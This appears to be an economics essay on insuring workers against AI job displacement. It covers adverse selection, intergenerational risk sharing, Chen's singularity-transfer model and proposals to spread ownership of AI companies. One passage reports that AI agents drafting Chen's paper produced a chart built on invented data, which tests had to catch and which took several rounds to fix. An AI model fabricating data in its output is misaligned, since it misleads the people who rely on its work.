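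People also acted on what they knew. In a second survey, of workers aged 25 to 65, families spent 2.7% less on food in the year before the main earner became unemployed, though their income had not yet fallen. Among couples in the first survey, spouses were about two percentage points more likely to start working if their partner put the chance of losing a job above 50% rather than at zero. Normally, about 4% of spouses started work between one round of the survey and the next.

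Private knowledge like this can destroy a market. Suppose ten workers each want $10,000 of cover. Nine have a 2% chance of losing their job and one has a 20% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. If all ten buy, its expected cost is $380 per policy. The expected payout to each of the nine safer workers is only $200. If they will pay at most 60% more than that, or $320, they all refuse to buy at $380, and the insurer is left with the riskiest customer. Real populations usually include someone riskier still, so the sorting continues.

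Insurers' usual remedies do not help enough. The more cautious of Hendren's two estimates of the markup insurers need is 77% in his main calculation. It falls only to 58% if claims start after six months, and it rises to 110% if the insurer accepts only people with at least five years in their job. Hendren also considers whether state benefits have crowded out a private market. He estimates that without them workers might pay three times the markup they would accept now, but that insurers would probably need 300% or more, which is still higher.

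Compulsion solves this problem because safe workers can't leave. If all ten workers have to pay $380, the fund breaks even. But each of the nine safe workers pays $60 more than the cover is worth to her, while the risky one pays $380 for something worth $3,200 to her. Sinn likewise argues in *Social Insurance, Incentives, and Risk Taking* that forcing adults into a common pool passes the Kaldor-Hicks test but makes the good risks worse off. It would be a Pareto improvement only if people agreed to it before they knew whether they were good or bad risks.

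The survey's implications for AI are less clear. The workers surveyed had inside knowledge of the particular firms that might lay them off. A bookkeeper may know that her employer is testing software to replace her, but she knows no better than an insurer whether AI will cut bookkeepers' pay across the country. Hendren notes that if unemployment risk were perfectly correlated across workers, insurance might be unprofitable even without private knowledge. Making insurance compulsory would not fix that, because a bigger pool doesn't help when everyone claims at once.

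The survey also bears on Kaplow's exception for people who underestimate their risk. On average, employees put their chance of losing their job at 15.7%, five times the true rate. Hendren treats this gap as mostly noise, since errors about a rare event tend to push the average answer up. But the survey provides no evidence that workers underestimated their risk of ordinary job loss. It is unknown whether they underestimate their risk of losing their jobs to AI.

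### People who cannot yet sign a contract

Sinn explains the missing market differently, arguing that private insurance comes too late in life. By the time someone is old enough to sign a contract, she and the insurer already know much about her talents, schooling and health. Her parents cannot legally sign earlier and pledge a large part of her future income to a company, an arrangement Sinn compares to bondage. A tax avoids this problem because it does not require such a contract.

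The argument about timing does not depend on his estimate that 85% of social insurance covers otherwise uninsurable risks, which is much weaker. He compared rich countries in 1988 and found that where government spending was higher by 1% of national income, private insurance premiums were lower by 0.15%. He concludes that only 15% of public protection replaces private insurance. But countries differ in many other ways, and the spending he counts includes roads and schools.

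Gordon and Varian (1985), in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing*, extend the argument to people not yet born. They see no reason to expect markets or families to share risk efficiently with future generations, since nobody can trade before birth (*Optimal Intergenerational Risk Sharing*). A government can borrow to help an unlucky generation and let a luckier one repay. They use this to defend borrowing in wars and recessions, and pensions that favored the generation that lived through the Depression.

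If AI hurts workers in the 2030s and makes the country much richer by the 2050s, the state has a strong reason to act. The debt from helping them need not fall on future wages, as long as the government can tax whoever receives the larger income. Ball and Mankiw asked what contract the generations would sign if they could all meet beforehand. They conclude that a public pension system should imitate that contract by either owning shares or paying lower benefits when shares do well. In an AI boom that raised share prices and cut wages, lower benefits would leave more money for workers, although pensioners who own no shares would suffer.

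Later generations can also refuse to pay. *Intergenerational Insurance* (2024) starts from the problem that full risk sharing cannot last if it requires transfers that people would reject once they are born. The state can include people in a scheme they never agreed to, but it cannot stop future voters from ending the scheme.

### Where AI displacement fits

The state has an advantage over private insurers when it can use its powers to remove an obstacle to insurance, such as customers leaving the pool or people being too young to join it, but it has little or no advantage when the obstacle is something neither can observe.

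| Why insurance is missing | Can the state do better? | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insured people take less care | Not with cash; subsidies for training may help | Little to the shock itself; more to job search, retraining and choice of career |
| Workers know their own risk | Yes, by making everyone join | Strongly if AI displaces some workers and spares others |
| People underestimate the risk | Yes, with compulsory cover | Unknown |
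| Some people are too young to sign, or unborn | Yes, through taxes and debt | Strongly |
| All workers lose together | Only if the state can tax those who gain | Strongly if AI lowers most wages |

Kaplow's objection is weakest for the shock itself, because no worker can make a general advance in AI more or less likely by being careful. However, Kaplow points out in his later book that when all workers lose together, the government cannot eliminate the risk, since its own budget suffers too. The money has to come from people who gain, and the argument about timing again helps the defenders. Someone who will found a leading AI company in 2040 may be a child today, so workers cannot buy insurance from her now, but a future government can tax her.

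If AI spares many workers, it matters which workers it displaces. *Social Insurance and Redistribution* allows for private insurance and finds that public insurance is still generally desirable when less productive workers face the greater risk of loss. This supports transfers if AI mostly displaces low-paid workers. If it displaces well-paid programmers but not cleaners, that argument no longer applies, and a scheme that replaces a share of lost pay could tax cleaners to support programmers.

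Moral hazard matters most for people who have not yet chosen a career. Suppose a student can become an electrician on a safe $52,000 or a translator on $60,000, with a 50% chance that AI will cut a translator's pay to $30,000. Translation pays $45,000 on average, so becoming an electrician is the better choice. If the state promises to replace 80% of any lost pay, a translator can expect $57,000. The student picks translation, and the country loses $7,000 a year on average. Charging translators a premium of $12,000 a year would correct this, much as Kaplow's premium would discourage building on the flood plain. The case for helping a translator who trained in 1998 is stronger, because she has already chosen her career and the transfer cannot distort that choice.

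A displaced worker still has to decide whether to retrain and how hard to look for work. A benefit that replaces half the gap between her old and new pay takes away half of every extra dollar she earns. The state could instead base the payment on the fall in average pay across her old occupation. She would then keep everything she earned in a new job, apart from ordinary taxes, and she could not raise the payment by making less effort. Kaplow observes that insurance can work much better when people have little influence over an event and outsiders can verify it. But the payment would often be the wrong size, because a translator who kept all her clients would receive the same amount as one who lost them all.

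## The case that explosive growth makes even wasteful transfers worthwhile

When AI lowers most wages at once, only the people whose incomes it raises can cover the losses, and taxing them wastes some of the money. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, accepts that this waste makes transfers a poor tool in normal times, but argues that a singularity, meaning a sudden jump in output, would change that. AI owners would have so much that even a wasteful transfer could leave displaced households far richer than before. The owners might gain too, if frightened households would otherwise stop AI.

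AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a specification in bullet points and 25 tests. One agent planned improvements, another made them, and others ran the tests, repeating the cycle whenever a test failed. He started from the best of five drafts, stopped after 36 rounds with two minor tests still failing, and corrected two sentences by hand. In the first round, the tests revealed a chart based on invented data, which the agents still had to fix in the fourth. The specification already contained the conclusion that abundance would overcome market frictions, and the agents had to build a model that illustrated it. The equations therefore clarify Chen's claim but are not independent evidence for it.

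### A household that can buy only some AI shares

The model has two groups. An ordinary household receives a share α of all consumption, 70% in his examples, and AI owners receive the rest. Total consumption grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a small probability p of a singularity, which multiplies total consumption by 1 + η and the household's share by φ, a number below one. The household's own consumption therefore changes by this factor:

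consumption after ÷ consumption before = φ(1 + η)

In the baseline case, η and φ are both 0.5. Output rises by half, the household's share falls from 70% to 35%, and its consumption drops by a quarter.

The household loses only if φ(1 + η) is below one, which may not happen. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) illustrates this with an economy that AI makes grow at 5% a year instead of 2%. After ten years it is 34% larger than it would have been at 2%, so labor's share could fall from 60% to about 45% before workers earned less than they would have without AI. If output grew tenfold and the household's share halved, it would be five times as rich and would need no help.

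The household can buy listed shares, but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that don't exist yet. Chen takes this obstacle from a 2012 paper by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. The missing market is central to his story, but he represents it in the equations only by the number φ, which already includes whatever the household earns on listed shares. If a private AI company listed its shares, φ would presumably rise a little. The model can't be used to calculate by how much, because Chen chooses φ instead of deriving it from what people can buy.

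Listed AI shares then become a partial substitute for insurance. In the baseline, a singularity more than triples the dividends of AI stocks, raises those of other stocks by only a fifth, and makes the household poorer. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to someone who has lost a quarter of her consumption. The household will therefore pay more for AI stocks, because they pay the most when it needs money most.

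Without the risk of a singularity, both kinds of stock would sell for about 9.5 times their yearly dividends. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no danger of extinction, Chen finds that AI stocks sell for 26.5 times dividends and other stocks for 13.3 times. If the household could trade private AI equity and so keep its 70% share, the same formula would give about 9.1 and 8.8, and nearly all of the gap would disappear. The ratio between the two prices is more informative than their levels, which are unrealistic because his parameters imply a safe interest rate of almost 13% a year when there is no singularity risk.

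Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that, from January 2024 to April 2026, the shares that moved most closely with the use of AI models beat those that moved least closely by about 0.6% a week. This is the opposite of what we would expect if investors treated AI stocks as insurance, because people accept a lower average return in exchange for protection.

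That doesn't refute Chen, because the period was short and investors may have been changing their minds. In his model, AI stocks rise from 10.4 to 26.5 times dividends when the yearly chance of a singularity rises from 0.1% to 1%, and anyone who already held them would have earned a huge return. Borri and colleagues also acknowledge that their result may reflect new expectations about which firms AI will help.

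Bond prices fit Chen's account better. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters read as good news about AI progress. Investors who expected AI to make them richer would have less reason to save, which should push yields up. In Chen's model, by contrast, a 1% chance of displacement lowers the safe interest rate by more than two percentage points. But greater uncertainty about the future could also explain the fall in yields. Even clear proof that investors fear displacement would not show that a government could relieve it.

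### Taxing the owners after the jump

Chen next lets the government tax AI owners' consumption after a singularity at a rate τ and give the money to the household. A fraction δτ of it is waste. The household's consumption, as a multiple of its old level, becomes

(1 + η) × [φ + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα) ÷ α]

The expression in square brackets replaces φ, so a transfer works in the model exactly as milder displacement would.

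In the baseline, the owners have 65% of all consumption after the singularity. A 20% tax takes 13% of the total, and with δ = 0.5, a tenth of the revenue is wasted. The remaining 11.7% raises the household's share from 35% to 46.7%. Since the economy is one and a half times as large as before, the household consumes as much as it did before the singularity.

Chen compares this with a much larger singularity, in which output grows tenfold (η = 9) and the household's share falls from 70% to 3.5%, a twentieth of its old level (φ = 0.05). He reasons that AI powerful enough to raise output that much would also displace far more labor. The next table uses his formula to calculate the household's consumption in both cases, as a multiple of its level before the singularity.

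| Tax on owners | Waste parameter δ | Baseline singularity | Large singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.81 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.11 | 4.02 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.06 | 3.52 |

He stresses the bottom right figure. A household that used to consume $60,000 would have $30,000 after the large singularity without a transfer and about $211,000 with one, despite the higher waste. The owners would still consume more than 22 times as much as before. The hold-harmless tax rate, the lowest tax on AI owners that leaves the household as well off as before the singularity, is about 20% in the baseline and under 4% in the large case, with δ at 0.5.

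Chen calls redistribution with δ = 0.9 "grossly inefficient", which overstates how harsh his test is. At a 30% tax, such redistribution wastes 27% of the money, less than half of what Okun said he would tolerate. A severe test would assume that 90% of the revenue is lost at any tax rate. The household in the large case would then end up at 0.91 of its old consumption, better than 0.50 but still a loss. With a 30% tax, that household avoids a loss if no more than 88% of the money is wasted. In the baseline, the limit is 40%.

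He also compares the household's position after the singularity with and without the transfer:

consumption with transfer ÷ consumption without = 1 + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα) ÷ (φα)

The growth term η drops out. With δ = 0.5, a 30% tax raises the household's consumption by 47% in the baseline and multiplies it by eight in the large case. These gains would be the same if output had not grown. The proportional gain is larger in the large case because the household has so little left and the owners have nearly everything. As in Okun's test, growth by itself is not a reason to accept more waste.

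The model also fixes the size of the jump, so no tax can shrink it. In reality, investors who expected the tax might build less. In the large case, with a 30% tax and δ = 0.9, the household still ends up better off than before the jump as long as output grows at least 2.8-fold, instead of tenfold. In the baseline, a 20% tax only just restores the household's old consumption, so any lost growth would leave it below that level. If the tax cut the rise in output from 50% to less than 12%, the household would have been better off without the tax.

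Transfers also lower the price of AI stocks, because a household with other protection needs the stocks less. In the large case without a tax, the model has no finite price for them, and a tax of a few percent restores one. According to the paper, there is no finite price because an extra dollar would be worth 160,000 times as much to the household after the singularity. That figure leaves out the tenfold growth in output. The correct multiple is 16, which is still high enough to rule out a finite price, because singularities can happen repeatedly in this part of the model.

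### How owners might gain from a tax on themselves

With the veto argument, Chen tries to show that owners could benefit too, not only the households that receive the transfer. In the earlier example, AI cuts the worker's income from $60,000 to $30,000 and raises the owner's from $120,000 to $240,000. The worker would ban AI if she could. But if the government promises to tax the owner $70,000, and half of that is wasted, the worker ends up with $65,000 and the owner with $170,000. Both prefer this to a ban. The owner would still rather have AI without the tax, so the plan benefits everyone only if the worker could really have stopped AI.

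In Chen's version, nobody knows beforehand who will benefit. A singularity raises output by half and has a 70% chance of favoring the household, whose share then rises. Otherwise its share halves, as in the baseline. The household can prevent any singularity by giving up 1% of its consumption forever, which represents the cost of the heavy government intervention needed to halt AI. Each year there is a 1% chance of a singularity, and 5% of singularities kill everyone.

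With a risk aversion of 10, the household chooses to veto AI, although the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one. By Chen's formulas, it would give up to 1.15% of its consumption to remove the risk, slightly more than the 1% a veto costs. If it could trade private AI equity, it would consume 50% more after either outcome and would let AI go ahead. Chen concludes that some calls to slow AI may be a rational response to a loss people can't insure against, rather than a dislike of technology.

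The example depends on an unusually cautious household. Someone with a risk aversion of 10 would rather have a guaranteed $32,400 than a coin toss between $30,000 and $60,000. Chen uses 4 for his stock prices, and at that level the household would not stop AI even if doing so were free. It would pay the 1% only if its risk aversion were about 9 or higher.

The argument is much less fragile if displacement is more severe. If the bad outcome is his large singularity, which halves the household's consumption, a risk aversion of 4 is enough for the argument to hold. The household would then give up 3.7% of its consumption to stop AI, with extinction left out of the calculation.

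### The trouble with extinction

Chen states the veto result formally as his Proposition 3, but the way it treats extinction makes it unreliable. The difficulty comes from how the model scores outcomes. A household that consumes c receives a score of

c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is above 1, this is negative for every level of consumption. With γ = 10, the household's old consumption scores −0.11, losing a quarter of it scores −1.48, and doubling it scores just below zero. The paper gives extinction a score of zero, so death scores higher than life at any level of consumption.

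The paper defends this choice as conservative because it makes a veto less likely, yet the household in the example still chooses one. But the choice makes the household's attitude to danger absurd. As the share of singularities that kill everyone rises from zero to 20%, the amount the household would pay to stop AI falls from 1.23% of consumption to 0.92%. The household stops objecting once the share passes about 15%, and it would pay to have a singularity if every one were fatal.

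Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids this by adding a constant to the score, so that life is better than death. He sets the constant so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of the value of a life. Applying his constant to Chen's example reverses half of the proposition, the claim that a household with access to complete markets would never stop AI as long as a veto cost it a little. If a singularity had a 5% chance of being fatal, the household would stop AI even then. It would let AI proceed only if fewer than about one singularity in 400 killed everyone.

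The household's objection in that situation doesn't come from missing insurance, and no transfer can change its mind, because money is useless to the dead. Jones finds more generally that people whose risk aversion is 2 or more should accept very little existential risk in exchange for growth. In his simplest model, AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 1, people would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

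The risk of extinction affects stock prices in a less troublesome way. It makes AI shares worse insurance, because they pay nothing if everyone is dead. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is twice that of other stocks if a singularity is never fatal, and 1.7 times that of other stocks if it has a one-in-five chance of being fatal.

### How large a transfer it would take

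The veto example still holds without extinction, since the household would pay 1.23% of its consumption to avoid a risk that costs 1% to stop. Chen says a transfer can remove the veto but doesn't calculate how large. With his parameters, δ at 0.5 and no extinction risk, a tax of just under 1% on the owners is enough, and the government has to collect it only if the bad outcome occurs.

The rate is so low partly because the household was already close to indifferent. The tax would have to be nearly 4% if a veto cost 0.5% of consumption instead of 1%, and about 9% if a veto cost nothing. Even these rates are well below the 20% needed to spare the household any loss. A 1% tax makes the gamble acceptable in advance, but after the bad outcome the household is still about 24% poorer than before.

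The example has a second flaw that affects the owners. In the good outcome, the household's 70% share would double to an impossible 140%, so the paper caps it at 100%, which leaves the owners with nothing. They face a 70% chance of that outcome and a 30% chance of more than tripling their consumption. On average, this makes them slightly worse off than if AI had stopped, so they would want the veto themselves, with or without a tax.

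The problem goes away if the good outcome leaves the shares at 70% and 30%, so that everyone becomes 50% richer. The household still stops AI if there is no transfer, and a tax of about 1% in the bad outcome is still enough to persuade it to go ahead. The owners then consume 1.5 times as much as before in the good outcome and 3.2 times as much, after tax, in the bad one. Both groups have better prospects than they would if AI were stopped. In this sense redistribution can be a Pareto improvement, and the result does not depend on the paper's mistakes.

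The argument then depends on whether households can and would stop AI. No single household can. A majority of voters might be able to stop it in one country, but AI built abroad could still displace them, in which case they would lose something by using their veto and still face the risk.

Some AI leaders seem to take the threat seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Fortune (2026). He was warning of a bad tax rather than a ban, but by the same reasoning, owners should compare a transfer with what voters would otherwise do to them. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor.

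The evidence on voters is weaker. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for government help such as retraining. If news of faster AI doesn't raise demand for help, it probably won't produce a majority for a ban. Still, the experiment tested reactions to a forecast, and people who have already lost income may react differently. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) summarizes research showing that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation.

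A promised transfer can persuade households not to veto AI only if they believe the government will pay it. Households have to give up their chance to stop AI before the singularity, while the owners pay afterwards, when a ban may no longer be possible. Chen therefore suggests designing the transfers in advance so that payments begin automatically if a singularity occurs.

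## The case for spreading ownership of AI before the gains arrive

Chen's transfer requires AI owners to pay after they become rich. Supporters of wider ownership would instead fix the missing market, so that workers already own part of the AI industry when its value jumps. Nobody would then have to pay compensation or decide who counts as displaced, although a later government could still seize or tax away the shares.

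### Companies nobody can buy yet

The main difficulty with this plan is that people cannot buy shares in companies that do not exist yet. *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*, the 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas that Chen builds on, describes this problem. In its model, new inventions take business from existing firms and make older workers' skills less valuable, while much of the profit goes to inventors who have only just entered the economy. Older people would have liked to buy shares in those inventions beforehand, but the inventors were still children.

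Owning the whole stock market does not solve this. Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 trillion today. People who are now students then found AI companies that come to be worth $150 trillion, and the old companies fall to $80 trillion. The market has more than doubled to $230 trillion, but someone who owned a slice of every company at the start has lost 20%. In general, if no money is added,

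investor's wealth after ÷ wealth before = (1 + g)(1 − n)

where g is the growth in the market's total value and n is the part of the new total that belongs to companies founded since. Here that is 2.3 × 0.35, or 0.8. The formula has the same form as Chen's φ(1 + η) for the displaced household. An index fund will eventually hold the new companies too, but it has to sell old shares and pay full price for the new ones.

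Some existing companies will produce part of the next wave of inventions, so their shares offer some protection. The three economists argue that investors accept lower average returns on fast-growing companies for this reason, and Chen's premium on AI stocks follows the same logic. The economists found support for their model in spending differences between successive generations of households.

Wider share trading can help spread ownership of existing private companies, but it cannot do so for companies that have yet to be founded. It also does not give workers money to invest.

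### What the public can buy in December 2026

Ordinary investors can now buy shares in most of the leading American AI labs or their parent companies. Google's parent company has been listed for two decades. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News. Anthropic went public on November 19.

OpenAI is the exception. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at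 least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

The premise that people cannot trade private AI capital fairly described OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the start of 2026. Of the three, it now fits only OpenAI, though it still fits smaller start-ups and all companies not yet founded.

But a listing makes shares tradable without making workers any richer. Whoever sells a share receives its full market value. The entire rise in Anthropic's value, from nothing to $1.5 trillion, went to its founders, staff and early investors. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. New shareholders gain only from later returns, which can be negative. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened on the exchange at $111.50 and traded at around $95 by mid-afternoon. By then, someone who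 bought in the offering was up 14%, while someone who bought at the opening was down 15%.

### A worker with $20,000 in savings

Suppose our worker has $20,000 saved and would lose $30,000 a year for 20 years. At 5% interest, the lost pay is worth

$30,000 × (1 − 1.05^(−20)) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $374,000

This is half the $750,000 she needed to replace the same pay forever at 4%. If she puts all her savings into AI shares, they have to rise nearly twentyfold to cover the loss and leave her savings intact. Anthropic's value, for example, would have to rise from $1.5 trillion to about $30 trillion, close to what the US economy produces in a year. The next table shows how the required rise depends on savings.

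| Savings held in AI shares | Multiple the shares must reach |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 76 |
| $20,000 | 20 |
| $100,000 | 4.7 |
| $400,000 | 1.9 |

Workers who live entirely from their pay have the most to lose from displacement but are the least able to hedge against it, because they have almost nothing to invest in AI shares. Someone with $400,000 in those shares could offset the lost pay if they only doubled in value.

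The worker can partly protect herself by buying AI shares, but she would probably lose much of her savings. Suppose there is a 10% chance of displacement, in which case AI shares rise fivefold. If investors have priced the shares fairly and we ignore interest, the shares must fall by 44% in the other 90% of cases to offset that gain on average. If she invests her $20,000 of savings in them and AI displaces her, she gains $80,000. That is worth about $6,400 a year for 20 years, a fifth of her lost earnings. If AI doesn't displace her, she loses $8,900, nearly half her savings.

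At those odds, she would need about $93,500 in AI shares to be fully covered, and few banks would lend her the missing $73,500 for such a risky investment. She could buy options, which pay more per dollar if the shares soar. But exchange-traded options usually expire within about three years, so if she were displaced in the fourth year, she would already have lost all the money she spent on them.

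All of this assumes that AI shares rise when AI displaces workers, but they might not. Competition between labs could pass most of the gains on to customers, or the profits could go to a company that does not exist yet.

### Whether investors expect transformative AI

If investors take the chance of transformative AI seriously, asset prices should move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with government bonds instead of AI shares. The price of a safe bond depends almost entirely on how much investors value having money in the future, while a share price also depends on the company's profits. Bond prices are therefore a better guide to what investors expect for the economy as a whole.

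They took 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and measured how yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. More than half the dates fell in 2025, so many of these windows overlap, and they used a regression to separate the effects. To test whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number in each year as the real releases.

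Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. A fall of that size adds about 2% to the price of a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% of the time in the longer one.

The evidence is stronger when releases are split into good and bad news about AI progress. The split depends on whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases, and for those, chance alone would produce a result this strong 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer. The other 13 releases showed no clear effect. A second test of the good-news releases, which keeps their dates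 fixed and shifts the bond data backward and forward in time, gave weaker results, with figures of 3% in the shorter window and 12% in the longer.

The S&P 500 and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no more around AI advances than around random dates. That is discouraging for a worker who hopes AI shares will jump when AI advances, though investors may already have expected the news about profits.

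It is harder to say what bond investors feared, if anything. The simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi tried, with a risk aversion of 2, implies that each release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. The total over all 30 releases is about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Greater uncertainty explains almost none of the fall in yields in this model. But the model assumes complete markets, which supporters of wider ownership say we lack, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call its assumptions implausible.

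Three other explanations could account for the fall in bond yields. Caleb Maresca argues that AI could shift wealth toward people who own risky assets. If the people whose demand sets bond prices expect to miss out, they save more, and yields fall even though the economy grows faster. Chen's explanation is similar. Ricardo Caballero offers a more optimistic one, in which AI enriches people who were already wealthy, they save much of what they gain, and some of that money goes into bonds. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would make the US government's debt safer, but the cost of insuring that debt against default barely changed around the releases, which is somewhat at odds with their explanation.

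Andrews and Farboodi also cite a finding by Daniel Björkegren that bears more directly on ownership. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. This would make sense if investors expected the profits from closed models to go to a few owners and the benefits of open ones to spread. That is only one possible reading, and Andrews and Farboodi conclude that their data cannot distinguish between the main explanations. The test does show that investors as a group take transformative AI seriously, but not that investors or workers expect displacement.

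### Shares bought at market price

Most workers cannot afford enough AI shares, but a government can borrow on a scale they can't and could buy shares on their behalf. If it pays the market price, the purchase works as insurance, with taxpayers bearing a loss if AI disappoints and sharing a gain if it succeeds. Founders and investors lose nothing, so the policy does not discourage them. It may speed up AI by making it easier for the companies to raise money, which is a drawback if the aim is to protect people from AI.

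Suppose a tenth of America's roughly 160 million workers lose $30,000 a year for 20 years. At the same odds as before, the government would need about $1.5 trillion of AI shares to cover their losses, as much as Anthropic was worth when it listed. If AI disappointed, taxpayers would lose about $670 billion.

That only works if the government pays the proceeds to the workers who lose their income. Nobody knows beforehand which tenth of workers that will be, so protecting them fully with their own shares would mean giving shares to every worker in advance. This would take $15 trillion of shares, more than five times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, and nine out of ten workers would turn out not to need the protection. Individual shares protect people against a loss that strikes everyone, but a common fund is a much cheaper way to protect them against individual bad luck.

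Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, reports that economists on the left and right object to the cost of a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by the government. The United States runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to build one up. Norway's fund began with oil money and now manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen.

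Norway is also an imperfect model because its fund spreads the country's wealth across thousands of companies around the world so that Norwegians depend less on oil. An American fund meant to insure workers against AI would do better to concentrate its investments in AI, since it has to pay out when they lose income to AI. Diversifying would make the fund a safer investment, but it would protect workers less against that loss.

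### Shares given voluntarily

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. It gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and mentions possible payments to "specific populations".

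At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% is worth $75 billion, or about $220 per American. The formula adds shares as the valuation rises. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and each step were 50% above the last, a tenfold rise would trigger five steps and bring the stake to 15%. That stake would be worth $2.25 trillion, thirty times its initial value. A good hedge for workers should work this way, with the public's share growing when AI companies gain the most.

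But workers have no right to any of the money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, its board decides whether to add more shares, and the fund could give everything to charities that have nothing to do with jobs. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Together with earlier pledges, the plan would commit roughly 20% of the company's shares to public benefit.

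Existing shareholders presumably bear the cost of a gift like this. People who bought shares in November knew about the plan and could offer less, so earlier owners probably paid for most of the first 5%. Because those owners agreed to the gift, it should discourage investment less than a tax would.

Elon Musk responded within hours by promising one SpaceX share to every American child, according to 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), a Chinese survey of such plans. His promise resembles universal basic capital, the idea that everyone should receive a stake in productive assets, often at birth. The child owns the shares, which have decades to grow. But a $1,000 stake would have to grow about 375-fold to cover our worker's loss, and giving shares at birth does nothing for someone who is 45 when she loses her job to AI.

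Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", in which each person would get a slice of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or donate it. This would be flawed insurance, because AI displaces workers when it becomes cheap compared with them, and the market price of a fixed slice of computing power would probably be falling at the same time. The slice might still do more useful work each year, but a displaced worker needs money to pay her rent.

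### Shares taken by law

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make large AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund. According to 凤凰网, the companies would hand over the stock only once, and the fund would pay Americans 5% of its value each year. About seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of that size in a survey reported by Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

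Sanders's announcement put the fund's value at $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. That would replace a thirtieth of what our worker loses, and people who have lost nothing would get the same amount. The payment would grow with the value of the shares without a new law, but AI shares would have to rise about thirtyfold for it to match her loss.

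The payout rule could also weaken the hedge. Leading AI labs make little profit or lose money, so they are unlikely to pay much in dividends soon. If they paid none, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, and after 14 years it would own about half its original shares. The public would therefore benefit much less from a jump in share values in the 2040s than from one in 2028.

A legally required transfer of shares is a tax, even though companies don't pay it in cash. A government that takes half of a company's shares is entitled to half of everything the company will ever distribute. The levy would not discourage investment before or after it if it came as a complete surprise and investors were sure it would never be repeated. But investors have been able to read about this one since June, and a government that takes half once will find it hard to convince them that it won't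 do so again.

Suppose a start-up needs $100 million from investors, including their normal return. It has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so its expected value is $150 million. If investors are certain that the government will take half the shares, their expected share is $75 million and they don't invest. If they think that levy is less than two-thirds likely, they still invest. A certain levy of a third would leave them exactly $100 million, because it would take only the rent, the $50 million above what they need. A lower rate would deter investment in start-ups with smaller expected profits.

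The levy would also fall on small investors. A worker who held $20,000 in Anthropic shares to protect herself against AI would lose $10,000 of them and receive about $1,000 a year in return. Ignoring interest, she would need about ten years to recover the loss.

The proposals differ in who would pay, and when.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | What a displaced worker could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
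| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | In one transfer, before most of the gains | The same yearly payment as everyone else |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | 5% at the start, more if the company grows | Nothing guaranteed |
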